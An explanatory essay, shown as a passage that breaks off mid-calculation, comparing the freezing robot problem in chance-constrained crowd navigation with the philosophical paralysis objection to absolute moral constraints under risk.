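# The freezing robot problem and the moral objection that strict limits on risk forbid almost every action

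## What the freezing robot problem and moral constraints are

The freezing robot problem is a failure of the software that steers mobile robots among people. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Diners keep crossing its path, and no gap between them stays open for long. A waiter with a tray would walk in anyway, and the diners would step aside, as they would for the robot. But the software estimates that the chance of hitting someone is too high on every route it has examined, so the robot stands still at the edge of the room.

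Strict limits on risk also pose a problem in moral philosophy. Many people accept that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good might come of it. That rule is easy to apply when someone knows what an act will do, but much harder to apply to driving a car, since every drive carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian.

### How a robot plans its way through people

The robot's steering software, which engineers call a planner, repeatedly predicts how people will move and picks the robot's next motion. Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, describe a planner in enough detail to follow a single round. They tested it in a simulated corridor six metres wide with up to twelve pedestrians, and then on a real robot among people walking back and forth across an arena.

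The robot begins each round by measuring each person's position, speed and direction. The planner then predicts each person's path by assuming that they will keep the same speed and direction. Since people do not walk that steadily, the prediction is a spread of likely positions around the expected one. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), explains that this spread tends to widen the further ahead a planner predicts, because uncertainty accumulates with each step and there are no measurements of future positions to correct it.

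Next the planner generates 400 candidate motions, most of them small variations on the plan from the previous round. Each covers the next four seconds in twenty steps. The planner scores every candidate on keeping to the route, holding a good speed, avoiding needless turns and staying clear of people. Scoring clearance from people alone takes 8,000 estimates of collision probability per round. The planner then blends the candidates into one plan, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. The robot carries out only the first step of that plan, and the process repeats with fresh measurements five times a second.

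The robot plans four seconds of movement, carries out a fifth of a second of it, and then revises the plan using new measurements. Engineers call this technique receding horizon control. It is a workable substitute for the ideal method, which is to work out in advance the best response to everything the robot might later observe. Trautman points out that this calculation is intractable in a crowd.

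The most important part of the process here is the collision limit, the highest estimated probability of collision that a plan may have and still be allowed. Engineers call this rule a chance constraint. Trevisan and colleagues set the limit at 5%. At each of the twenty steps, the estimated probability that the robot is in contact with anybody has to stay below that figure, so the limit covers the crowd as a whole and not each person separately. A candidate that exceeds the limit receives a penalty so large that the candidate counts for almost nothing in the blend. The blend is an average, and the researchers concede that it can itself exceed the limit. Risk below 5% still lowers a candidate's score, so a candidate with a 1% chance of collision scores better than an otherwise equal one with 4%. The planner therefore trades risk against speed and progress up to the limit and refuses it beyond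 that point.

A limit of this kind is less strict than robust optimisation, an older approach in which a plan has to be safe against every movement that people might make within set bounds. Trevisan and colleagues note that robust optimisation often leaves no plan at all in dense crowds, and they present chance constraints as the more flexible alternative. A robot that freezes under a 5% limit therefore does so even though it is allowed to take some risk.

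A feasible plan satisfies every limit the planner has been given. When no plan is feasible, the robot needs a fallback, which is usually to stop. One of the planners that Trevisan and colleagues used for comparison loosens its constraints when it cannot find a feasible plan, and brakes if that does not help. Their own planner always includes standing still among its 400 candidates as a fallback. The planner tries again a fifth of a second later. If the crowd is still as thick, it will probably get the same result, and after several of these brief stops the robot can appear to have stopped for good.

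### What counts as freezing

Later researchers cite the definition of the freezing robot problem in Trautman and Krause's *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). They write that once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, the planner "decides that all forward paths are unsafe". The robot then either stops where it is or dodges people unnecessarily.

The name suggests only a robot at a standstill, so the second half of that definition is easy to overlook. In an example in Trautman's thesis, from Caltech's Chandler dining hall, the planner made no allowance for people giving way and chose a long detour around them, and the robot ran into a wall. The diners' recorded tracks from the same run show them passing between one another. Trautman asks the reader to imagine everyone in a room behaving as the robot did, all trying to edge along the wall at once.

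The definition doesn't specify how a planner judges a path unsafe. The clearest way is a collision limit, since a path is either under the limit or over it. Trautman's own analysis instead scores each path by adding penalties for collisions to the length of the route. Not every halt counts as freezing, since a robot should wait when a trolley blocks a doorway. Trautman calls freezing a fault because a way through a crowd typically exists and the robot fails to take it.

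A stopped robot can look the same to an observer whether or not it has a collision-free path. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) reports that a simulated robot sometimes waited in dense crowds because the predicted positions of the people covered most of the floor and left few low-cost routes. The paper distinguishes this from the classical freezing robot problem, in which no collision-free path exists at that moment, and suggests that changing the cost function would reduce the waiting without requiring a new kind of planner.

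There is a way through a crowd because people make room. In one of Trautman's recordings, several pedestrians walk shoulder to shoulder towards a person coming the other way. Before they notice that person, their projected paths leave no gap, but moments later they have all adjusted slightly and there is space to pass. A non-cooperative planner, which predicts people's paths as if they would not react to the robot, cannot predict that space. A cooperative planner predicts how the robot and the people will adjust to one another. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), a journal article by Trautman and three colleagues, argues that a robot can avoid freezing if its planner predicts this cooperation.

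The problem persists more than a decade later. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it often affects planners that learn by trial and error too, because most nearby actions in a dense crowd register as risky. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) list freezing as one possible failure when a planner with a collision limit uses predictions that are more uncertain than they need to be.

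### What a moral constraint is

A moral constraint forbids a kind of act no matter how much good it would do. For example, someone finds a wallet on a café table while its owner is at the counter. The owner is rich enough not to miss the cash, which would do far more good if given to a famine charity. Most people would still say that the finder may not take the wallet. They would probably say the same even if taking it would prevent two other thefts.

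That last variation distinguishes a constraint from a strong dislike of theft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a constraint gives a person a stronger reason not to do a certain type of act than to prevent other acts of that type. The finder has a duty not to steal, rather than a duty to minimize the number of thefts in the world. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that the restriction does not come from any special relationship, such as that of parent to child, so the finder owes it even to a stranger.

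The rival approach is consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one that brings about the best state of affairs, with harms weighed against benefits. A consequentialist can think theft or killing very bad. But Rawling explains in *Deontology* that treating killings as bad means wanting fewer of them, so someone might have to kill one innocent person if nothing else would stop others from killing several. Counting each killing as ten times as bad doesn't change this, because the one killing and the several it would prevent all become ten times as bad.

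The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) recounts the usual illustration, a case called Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will soon die of organ failure, and a sixth, who is healthy, has organs that would save them all. If only the number of deaths matters, the surgeon should kill the healthy patient to save the other five. People who find that monstrous are usually relying on a constraint against killing.

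Philosophers disagree about how firm moral constraints are. Absolutism is the view that some constraints can never be outweighed. Immanuel Kant and the twentieth-century philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held this view about certain acts, and Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other philosophers accept constraints but think they may be broken when that is the only way to avert a catastrophe. Rawling calls these "threshold constraints", a phrase that can be confusing because the threshold is an amount of harm to avert, not a probability of harm.

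### From certain results to risky ones

In Transplant, the surgeon knows exactly what will happen. The outcomes are also certain in the best-known case in the subject, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, suggest two reasons why ethical theories have traditionally treated outcomes as certain. Doing so keeps complicating factors out of a problem that is already hard. Philosophers may also have assumed that ethics settles what matters, while decision theory, the study of rational choice, handles the probabilities.

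The first reason seems good. If the surgeon had only a 60% chance of saving the five, a reader who objected to the killing might be objecting to the poor odds. But a constraint worked out on cases where the outcomes are known leaves unclear how it applies to ordinary life, where people rarely know for sure what their acts will do.

Much of ordinary life involves risk imposition, which means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. A driver who takes a friend to the airport imposes a small risk on every pedestrian along the way, though nearly always no one is hurt. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver has done anything to those pedestrians that needs justifying. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) examines one popular answer, that being put at risk is itself a harm even if no accident happens.

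Placani and Broadhead list five meanings of "risk". The one that matters for a collision limit is the probability of an unwanted event, as someone estimates it before acting. Whether a plan complies with a 5% limit depends on that estimate rather than on the outcome, so a plan with an estimated 3% chance of collision complies even if the robot then bumps into somebody. Moral rules about risk have to work in a similar way if people are to use them, because a driver deciding whether to set out does not know how the journey will end.

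What a constraint forbids also matters. Some philosophers hold that the ban on killing is fundamentally a ban on intending to kill. On that view, the airport driver does not break it, because risking a death is different from intending one, and the good the journey does may justify the risk. Others hold that the ban covers causing a death. A driver who hits and kills a pedestrian may then have broken the ban unintentionally, and every drive carries some chance of doing so. The robot's rule is much closer to this second kind of ban, since a collision limit applies to contact regardless of intent.

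If a ban on causing death also rules out every act that might cause one, it rules out driving and almost everything else. Philosophers call this complaint the paralysis objection. Similarly, a planner with a collision limit can reject every path across a cafeteria, leaving the robot stuck. The two rules may fail for the same reason if small chances of harm add up in any busy place until every act exceeds the limit. But the robot may have stopped only because its planner wrongly assumed that the diners would never step aside, and a moral rule against risking harm need not include that mistake.

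## The argument that strict limits on risk forbid almost every action

The paralysis objection is a short argument with a conclusion that nobody believes. Applied to a ban on killing, it runs:

1. Killing an innocent person is wrong, whatever good it would do.
2. If that is so, any act with some chance of killing an innocent person is also wrong, whatever good it would do.
3. Nearly every act has some chance of killing an innocent person.
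4. So nearly every act is wrong.

The same argument works against bans on lying, theft and breaking promises. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject a premise. Critics of absolutism generally reject premise 1, that no benefit could ever justify a killing. Defenders mostly dispute premise 2, the step from a ban on killing to a ban on any chance of killing.

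Premise 3 is hard to deny. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that even making toast carries some chance, on the order of one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. Staying in bed does not remove the risk of violating a constraint either. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that whatever people do, they might be breaking a promise they have forgotten. If any chance of breaking a promise makes an act wrong, no act is permissible. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar conclusion from the unforeseeable long-run effects of everyday acts.

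Premise 2 needs more support. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, observes that someone who would never torture a child to secure everyone else's happiness has not yet taken a position on running a small risk of torturing one. One argument for premise 2 treats a killing as infinitely bad, which would explain why no amount of good can justify it. A millionth of an infinite amount is still infinite, so no amount of good could justify a one-in-a-million chance of killing either. Anyone who accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2 therefore needs a different explanation of why no benefit outweighs a killing.

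### How the problem arose for rights

Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a description of a research project, credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with first raising the problem of risk for theories of rights, in 1974. Nozick thought of rights as boundaries around a person, and wrote that acts which risk crossing a boundary "pose serious problems" for such a theory. The project description attributes the problem to his commitments that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk of harm is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Together, these commitments imply premise 2. Nozick considered banning all risky acts, or allowing them if people compensate anyone they harm. The project description finds neither solution entirely satisfactory.

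Smith gives a good reason to think that people have a right against mere risk. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber that comes up is empty, so the man is unharmed, and he never finds out. The act still has the usual marks of a rights violation. The shooter's enjoyment could not justify it, a bystander would have been permitted to use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it. The obvious explanation is that the sleeper had a right not to be put at risk. But then the neighbour seems to have the same right not to be put at risk by someone using a toaster.

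The rights theorist Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1990 that avoiding paralysis would require a threshold between risks that violate rights and risks that do not. According to Stockholm University, Thomson thought that any such threshold would be vague and that rights against risk would multiply out of control. Dennis McKerlie had raised a different worry in 1986, that a theory built on individual claims seems to recommend spreading a risk thinly over many people so that nobody bears enough of it to complain. These discussions stayed scattered for decades. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff remarked in their 2011 survey of the literature that risk had not really become a topic in its own right in moral philosophy.

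### Any probability, certainty only, or a threshold

An absolutist needs a rule for acts that might be of a forbidden kind. Huemer identifies three natural candidates and objects to all of them.

An absolutist could hold that an act is wrong if it has any probability of being of the forbidden kind. This is premise 2, and it leads to paralysis. Alternatively, the absolutist could apply the ban only when someone is certain that the act is of that kind. But people are almost never certain of this, so the ban would have little point. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes the predicament as a choice between permitting nothing and permitting everything.

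The remaining option is the threshold view, which forbids a risky act, regardless of its benefits, if the probability of breaking the constraint exceeds a set level. Below that level, a large enough benefit can justify the risk. This view denies premise 2 and has the same form as a robot's collision limit. It also fits how people talk about acceptable risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that nobody can give a principled reason for setting the maximum risk of killing at 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. The complaint is fair, but laws also set speed limits and voting ages without a principled reason for the exact number.

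Accumulated risks are a deeper problem. The best-known illustration is a case that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published in 2006 and the Stanford Encyclopedia retells. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A sniper can prevent each avalanche only by shooting the skier. Suppose that the sniper ought to kill a skier who is doing this deliberately but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger, and that a 5% chance of killing an unaware skier is the most the sniper may risk. Each skier has a 4% chance of being unaware, independently of the other. Considered alone, either shot is therefore permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is unaware is just under 8%, so the sniper must not shoot both. If a defender insisted on judging each shot separately, the verdict would depend on the ammunition, because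 a sniper with two bullets would be allowed to kill both skiers, while one who had to hit both with a single bullet would not.

Huemer thinks this breaks a principle nobody should give up: if it is all right to do one thing whether or not one does another, and all right to do the second whether or not one does the first, then it is all right to do both. The "whether or not" condition matters because the effect of one act can depend on another. A bomb disposal officer may be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, yet set it off by cutting both. The two shots on the mountain do not interact in this way.

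One way to restore consistency is to apply the threshold to a whole series of acts, so that shooting one skier uses up most of the allowed risk. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent, so a limit on the series forbids nearly any system of criminal justice. Applying the limit separately to the risks each person has taken is absurd in a different way. With a threshold of 5%, a new juror could convict on a 95% probability of guilt, while a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%.

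Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than a 4% chance of being wronged. The proposal also permits criminal justice, which is bound to punish some innocent people but puts any given person at little risk. Huemer replies with a case in which the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. The other is to have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. The proposal forbids the shooting but allows the missile, because no single civilian faces more than a 10% risk. The proposal goes wrong, Tenenbaum explains, because whoever dies will be a particular person with a claim not to have been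 killed, even if no one can identify the victim in advance. The killer could foresee that there would be such a person.

Another reply is to ban only intentional killing. This denies premise 3, since driving and making toast carry no real chance of killing someone intentionally. Jackson and Smith object that people cannot be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks a ban on consciously intended killing might answer that objection, but he raises another. Sometimes a person clearly intends to harm someone without knowing whether the target is innocent, as in the sniper case, so we still have to decide how much doubt is too much. Requiring that the killer aim at an innocent person as such would not help, because a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could then argue that the plan would have worked just as well if everyone below had been a soldier.

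A ban on intentional killing also does not cover recklessness, so some other principle has to explain why a driver may not race past a school.

Huemer solves the problem by denying premise 1. If the reason against killing has a very large but finite weight, the reason against a 1% chance of killing has a hundredth of that weight. Enough good could then outweigh the reason against even an act that is certain to kill, though it might take an extreme emergency. Huemer doubts that any evidence favours absolutism over this moderate position.

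### Letting rights give way

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, also denies premise 1, but keeps a right against every risk of harm, however small. On this account, someone who makes toast infringes the neighbour's right but is still permitted to make it.

In McCarthy's main example, which does not involve risk, someone falls suddenly ill and can survive only by taking a small amount of a drug that belongs to a neighbour who is away on holiday. Taking it is plainly permissible, but the patient has to compensate the neighbour afterwards, which shows that the neighbour still owned the drug. So people may sometimes infringe a right. Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that an infringement is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right.

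To extend this to risk, McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or as one unit of harm for certain. Most everyday risks are then such small burdens that a little pleasure or convenience can justify them. Speeding needs a stronger justification, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. McCarthy keeps a trace of premise 1 for the greatest burdens, such as exposing someone to high levels of radiation, which McCarthy thinks no amount of good would normally justify.

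The account avoids paralysis, but Smith reports a worry that it makes rights too weak. The only benefit of toast over bread is a small pleasure, and if that is enough to justify infringing a right, the right offers little protection. Someone can accept the verdict about the drug and still deny that the pleasure of toast could ever justify infringing anybody's rights.

McCarthy also has to explain why some equally small risks seem much worse than others. Suppose a Sunday drive for pleasure puts Jones, who lives by the road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. The driver would get just as much enjoyment from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a gun that has a million chambers and one bullet. The risk to Jones and the driver's enjoyment are the same in both cases, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests the difference lies in intention, because the roulette player means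 to put Jones at risk. Smith replies with the example of someone whose toaster has broken and who plays the roulette only because they have been offered toast in return. This person has no wish to endanger anybody, yet the act is hardly any better. Sune Holm has proposed looking at the person's reasons for acting instead, but Smith thinks the same example defeats this proposal too.

Requiring compensation for risk raises a similar problem. The duty to pay for the drug was McCarthy's evidence that taking it infringed a right. If making toast infringes a right too, the person making it seems to owe the neighbour compensation, as a driver does every pedestrian along the route. Nobody could find and pay all those people, so a strict duty to compensate for risks would keep people at home just as a ban would. Paying only when somebody gets hurt is much more practical, and motor insurance works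 roughly like that. But then a neighbour whose house does not burn down is owed nothing, so there is no longer a duty to pay as evidence that a right was infringed. Money also cannot compensate a neighbour who has died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sven Ove Hansson instead seeks to justify imposing risks through fair systems of risk-taking that work to the advantage of the people exposed.

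### Asking whether the harm would be normal

Smith agrees that people have a right against risk, but denies premise 2 by limiting the right to high risks. Smith argues that probability alone cannot determine which risks are high. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. A shooter picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder, aims at someone and fires. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold. But a bystander would still be right to intervene, even if there were so many revolvers that the risk was lower than the risk from making toast.

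Smith suggests that the two cases differ in how much explanation a death would need. If the toaster killed the neighbour, there would have to be faulty wiring or a gas leak, and some reason why nobody put the fire out. A death from the revolver would need no further explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal a place for it as any other. Smith calls a risk high in this sense when the harm would be a fairly normal result of the act, however improbable. In the same way, it is normal for any particular ticket to win a fair lottery.

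Smith makes this more exact by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are. The most normal have rank zero, the next most normal have rank one, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is the difference in rank between the most normal situations in which someone does the act and the most normal situations in which the act causes the harm. This difference is zero in the revolver case, however many revolvers there are, and large in the toast case. A person's right is that others not act in ways that make harm to that person too normal a result.

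The proposal also works well for risks that fall on many people. In the most normal situation where an act harms somebody in a group, it harms some particular member, so harm to that member is exactly as normal as harm to somebody in the group. When the group faces a high risk in this sense, at least one member therefore does too, whereas a high probability of harming somebody can be spread across so many people that each has only a small chance of being harmed.

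Smith's account gives less comfortable results when an abnormal outcome is probable. In an example Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If those chances are independent, the probability that using the river harms somebody is more than 60%. In a variant, high fences and penalties for trespass keep people away from the river, but the chemical is more dangerous to anyone who does touch the water, so the probabilities are unchanged. Harm to any one person would then need special explanation, so using the river might violate nobody's rights, while using the pond violates the neighbour's. Smith accepts that the river could be the better choice. Adding a separate limit on the probability of harm to each person, which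 Smith leaves open, would not change this, because one in a million is still tiny. Anyone who thinks the river must be worse has to explain why without appealing to rights.

Smith tentatively suggests that normality matters because it affects responsibility. If someone makes toast and faulty wiring starts a fatal fire, that person is not fully responsible for the death. The roulette player is fully responsible, no matter how many revolvers there were. This explanation is plausible for faults nobody knew about, but less plausible for the river, where the man knows that somebody will probably climb the fence.

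### Treating a risk as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum objects to an assumption that helps make premise 2 attractive, that the morality of a risky act depends on the seriousness of a wrong multiplied by its probability. This makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of some value as possible, as an investor tries to maximize returns, but obeying a constraint is not a matter of maximizing a value. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, it is not obvious that raising the probability of having lied shows any disrespect, let alone disrespect in proportion to that probability.

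Probability still matters to Tenenbaum, who imagines a lorry driver tempted to take a short cut across farmland where children often play. The driver may not take it, even to deliver food to famine victims when there is a significant chance that the road will take too long. But if the famine continues into September, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children off the fields during harvest, the driver should take the short cut. Tenenbaum denies that the two journeys differ only in how much of the same wrong each involves.

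On this view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and doing something intentionally usually requires knowing that one is doing it. A person making toast usually knows that this will not kill the neighbour, and so is not killing anybody, even to a tiny degree. Killing, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, each with its own rule. Tenenbaum's sample rules forbid killing, allow people to endanger a life only for a very significant good, and let them impose trivial risks for small goods. A high-speed chase might therefore be permissible to stop a murderer but not to get an apology from a driver who cut in. Making toast falls under the rule for trivial risks. So Tenenbaum can keep premise 1 as a rule about killing and reject premise 2, because a ban on one kind of act does not automatically extend to another.

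Whether an act counts as endangering someone depends on more than the probability of harm, so this is not a threshold view. Tenenbaum says he drives badly and shoots even worse, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fires at from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering. Where probability does matter, the boundary is vague, and a very small difference in risk cannot make a wrong act permissible, just as aiming a millimetre further from a bystander does not make it all right to shoot.

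Because risks accumulate, Tenenbaum has to accept that each act in a series can be permissible when the whole series is not, which Huemer finds absurd. In one example, an office worker who brings a dog to work knows that one colleague is allergic to dogs, but not which one. The allergy is dangerous only if the dog and the colleague get stuck together in a lift, which is so unlikely that an occasional trip is acceptable. Then the office worker gets a new job operating the lift and rides in it with the dog all day. No single trip has become more dangerous, but bringing the dog every day is wrong. Tenenbaum thinks that bringing the dog every day is an act in its own right, and that someone who knows they are doing it cannot choose to consider only one trip at a time.

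The verdict on the dog seems right, and it weakens Huemer's principle. Tenenbaum says that declaring war is a different act from fighting each battle, and that setting up a justice system is different from holding each trial, but that firing six guns in a row is no different from taking one shot with the same total risk. He gives no general test for telling these cases apart, which leaves a lot to judgement.

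### Comparing the acts that are available

Lee-Stronach takes a more formal approach. Critics of absolutism had rejected a handful of rules and concluded that no rule would work. Lee-Stronach instead writes down what an adequate rule would have to do and proves which kinds of rule can do it. There are five conditions:

- **Action guidance:** the rule classes every act that has any moral features as either permissible or impermissible.
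- **Permissible risk:** some acts are permissible even though they might break a constraint.
- **Impermissible risk:** some acts are absolutely impermissible even though they are not certain to break one.
- **Moral equivalence:** morally equivalent acts in equivalent situations get the same verdict, whether one describes them singly or as a series.
- **Moral dominance:** if someone must choose between two acts that do equal good, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

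A rule that forbids any act with some probability of being wrong fails the condition of permissible risk, and one that forbids only acts certain to be wrong fails the condition of impermissible risk. Lee-Stronach proves that no rule for judging acts without considering their alternatives can meet all five conditions.

The proof first shows that such a rule must contain a cut-off. If some risks are permissible and others are not, and only the riskiness of the act itself counts, the verdict must change at some point. The cut-off could be a probability or some other statistical measure of risk. Enough permissible risks can together pass the cut-off. They are then permissible when described one by one but impermissible when described as a single course of action, which contradicts moral equivalence. This step assumes that each moral feature of an act counts for the same amount whatever other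 features are present. Lee-Stronach names Tenenbaum among those who avoid the result by denying that assumption.

A separate proof does not rely on it. Suppose the cut-off is a 5% chance of killing someone, and a driver whose brakes have failed can only steer left, with an 8% chance of killing someone, or right, with a 30% chance. A rule applied to each act separately forbids both. Moral dominance requires steering left, and a rule can require that only by comparing the two acts.

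Comparing options is not enough to preserve the constraint against killing. Suppose a rule tells people to maximize expected moral value, scoring a killing at minus 1,000 and each person helped at plus one. Under this rule, killing one person to help 1,001 others is the right choice. A larger penalty only raises the number of people who must be helped to justify the killing. Lee-Stronach shows that two other rules satisfy all five conditions and preserve the constraint. Both accept premise 1, since neither ever permits killing someone with certainty for the sake of a greater good, and both deny premise 2.

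One approach ranks acts by how well they avoid wrongdoing and considers other benefits only to break ties. It always leaves a person with a permissible act, because the act with the least expected wrongdoing is permissible even if it carries some risk. But it is far stricter than ordinary morality. If eating cold bread is even slightly less likely to kill the neighbour than making toast, making toast is forbidden. The condition of permissible risk requires only that some risky acts be permissible, so a rule can satisfy it and still forbid most of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this approach "implausibly fanatical" and notes that in 2018 Lee-Stronach combined it with a policy of neglecting small probabilities. That would allow making toast, but someone would have to decide which probabilities are small enough to neglect.

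The other rule caps the weight that good results can have against a constraint. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never count for more than 100 units in total, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts for 1,000 units against an action. Saving lives can then never justify killing someone with certainty, but it can justify a risk of up to 10% if enough people are saved. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone counts for a millionth of a unit, which even the benefit of a slice of toast might outweigh.

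A ceiling looks arbitrary because it is not obvious why helping one person should count for less when others benefit too. Lee-Stronach defends it by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong in the process. For example, someone who tortures a child to make a whole society happy deserves little or no moral credit for that happiness. This argument gives defenders of premise 1 the explanation they need without making any killing infinitely bad.

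Risks still cause a problem when they add up. Suppose two separate acts each have a 9% chance of killing someone and each do good worth 95 units. Either alone is permissible, because the risk counts against it by only 90 units. Together the risks count for about 180, while the good cannot count for more than 100. If the ceiling covers everything a person does, then doing one of these acts makes the other wrong, the same problem that arose for the juror who had to account for a previous conviction. If the ceiling applies to each act separately, whether the two are permissible depends on whether they count as one act or two, as it did for the sniper with a single bullet.

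## How a limit on collision probability leaves a robot with no path

Risks that each look negligible also add up for a robot. A planner with a collision limit has to add them explicitly each time it checks a candidate motion, so anyone can follow the arithmetic and see where a route across a crowded room exceeds the limit.

### The problem the planner solves

Serfling and colleagues write the planning problem in a standard form. With the collision limit written as δ, it is:

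> Minimise E[cost of the plan]
> subject to P(Cₜ) ≤ δ for every step t from 1 to T

T is the number of steps in the plan, and Cₜ is the event that the robot touches someone at step t. For a limit of 5%, δ is 0.05. E is the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes. The cost usually rises with the distance left to the goal and with abrupt commands to the motors.

The planner must reject any plan that breaks the limit, however good the plan is otherwise, so if every plan breaks it at some step, the problem has no solution. Mohamed, Ali and Liu (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, warn that this becomes more likely as the number of moving people grows, because each person adds constraints. They also say that fixed limits are one reason such planners are overcautious.

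### Small risks from several people

The robot avoids a collision only if it misses everybody. Suppose its chance of hitting the first person is p₁, its chance of hitting the second is p₂, and so on up to pₙ. If these chances are independent, the probability of missing everyone is the product of the separate chances of missing each person. The probability of hitting at least one person is whatever remains:

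> P(collision) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the limit on collision probability is 5% and each person along a route has a 1% chance of being hit, the robot may pass five people but not six. The chance of hitting at least one person is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, with five people and 5.9% with six. The sixth person puts the route over the limit despite being no closer to the robot and no more likely to be hit than the other five.

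The number of people a robot may pass depends heavily on the risk each one adds. At 0.1% per person, the same limit permits 51 people, but at 2% it permits only two. Someone on the far side of the hall adds almost nothing to the total risk, so the limit mainly restricts how many people can be near the route.

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful for people who walk together. If a robot misses one person in a couple walking arm in arm, it will probably miss the other too, so the risk from the pair is closer to 1% than to 2%. Serfling and colleagues need this assumption to keep the calculation manageable, but it makes groups look more dangerous than they are.

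Some planners avoid the accumulation by applying the limit to each person separately. This allows a higher total risk. With a limit of 5% per person, a plan could carry a 5% chance of hitting each of 20 people, which is a 64% chance of hitting somebody. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, tested a planner of this type in simulation, using the recorded movements of 20 pedestrians drawn at random from public datasets. Even with this looser kind of limit, the robot reached its goal safely in only three of five runs, while planners with two other safety rules succeeded every time. Five runs are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that judging each person separately is not enough to keep a robot moving.

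Crowding can delay a robot even without a strict limit. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* penalizes closeness to people but has no cut-off. The robot had no collisions in 300 simulated trials, but the share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7% to 59% as the crowd grew denser.

### Why forecasts spread with time

Each person's share of the risk depends on how precisely the planner can predict where that person will be. The planner can usually locate a person to within a few centimetres at present, and it estimates their velocity from recent positions, with some error. It then predicts their future position by multiplying the velocity by time and adding the result to the present position, so the error in velocity is multiplied by time as well. People also speed up and turn, so the planner adds a little more uncertainty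 at every step.

Serfling and colleagues combine these steps in one equation, Σₜ₊₁ = FΣₜFᵀ + Q. Σₜ is a covariance matrix, a table of numbers that describes how uncertain the person's position and velocity are at step t. The matrix F carries this uncertainty forward, turning uncertainty about velocity into uncertainty about position, and Q is the extra uncertainty from changes in speed and direction. The planner can shrink Σ only with a new measurement, so the uncertainty grows with every step of a forecast.

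Suppose someone is walking towards the robot and the planner expects them to pass one metre to its side. They collide if the centres of their bodies come within half a metre of each other. The planner knows the person's sideways position with a standard deviation of 5 cm and their sideways speed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. (Standard deviation measures spread. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre.) If they will draw level in one second, the standard deviation of the sideways position grows to 21 cm and the chance of collision is 0.8%. The figures are 40 cm and 11% for two seconds, and 80 cm and 24% for four. The plan therefore breaks a 5% limit if the meeting is more than about a second and a half away, even though the planner still expects a metre to separate them. The calculation leaves out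 Q, the allowance for people changing their minds, which would increase the spread further.

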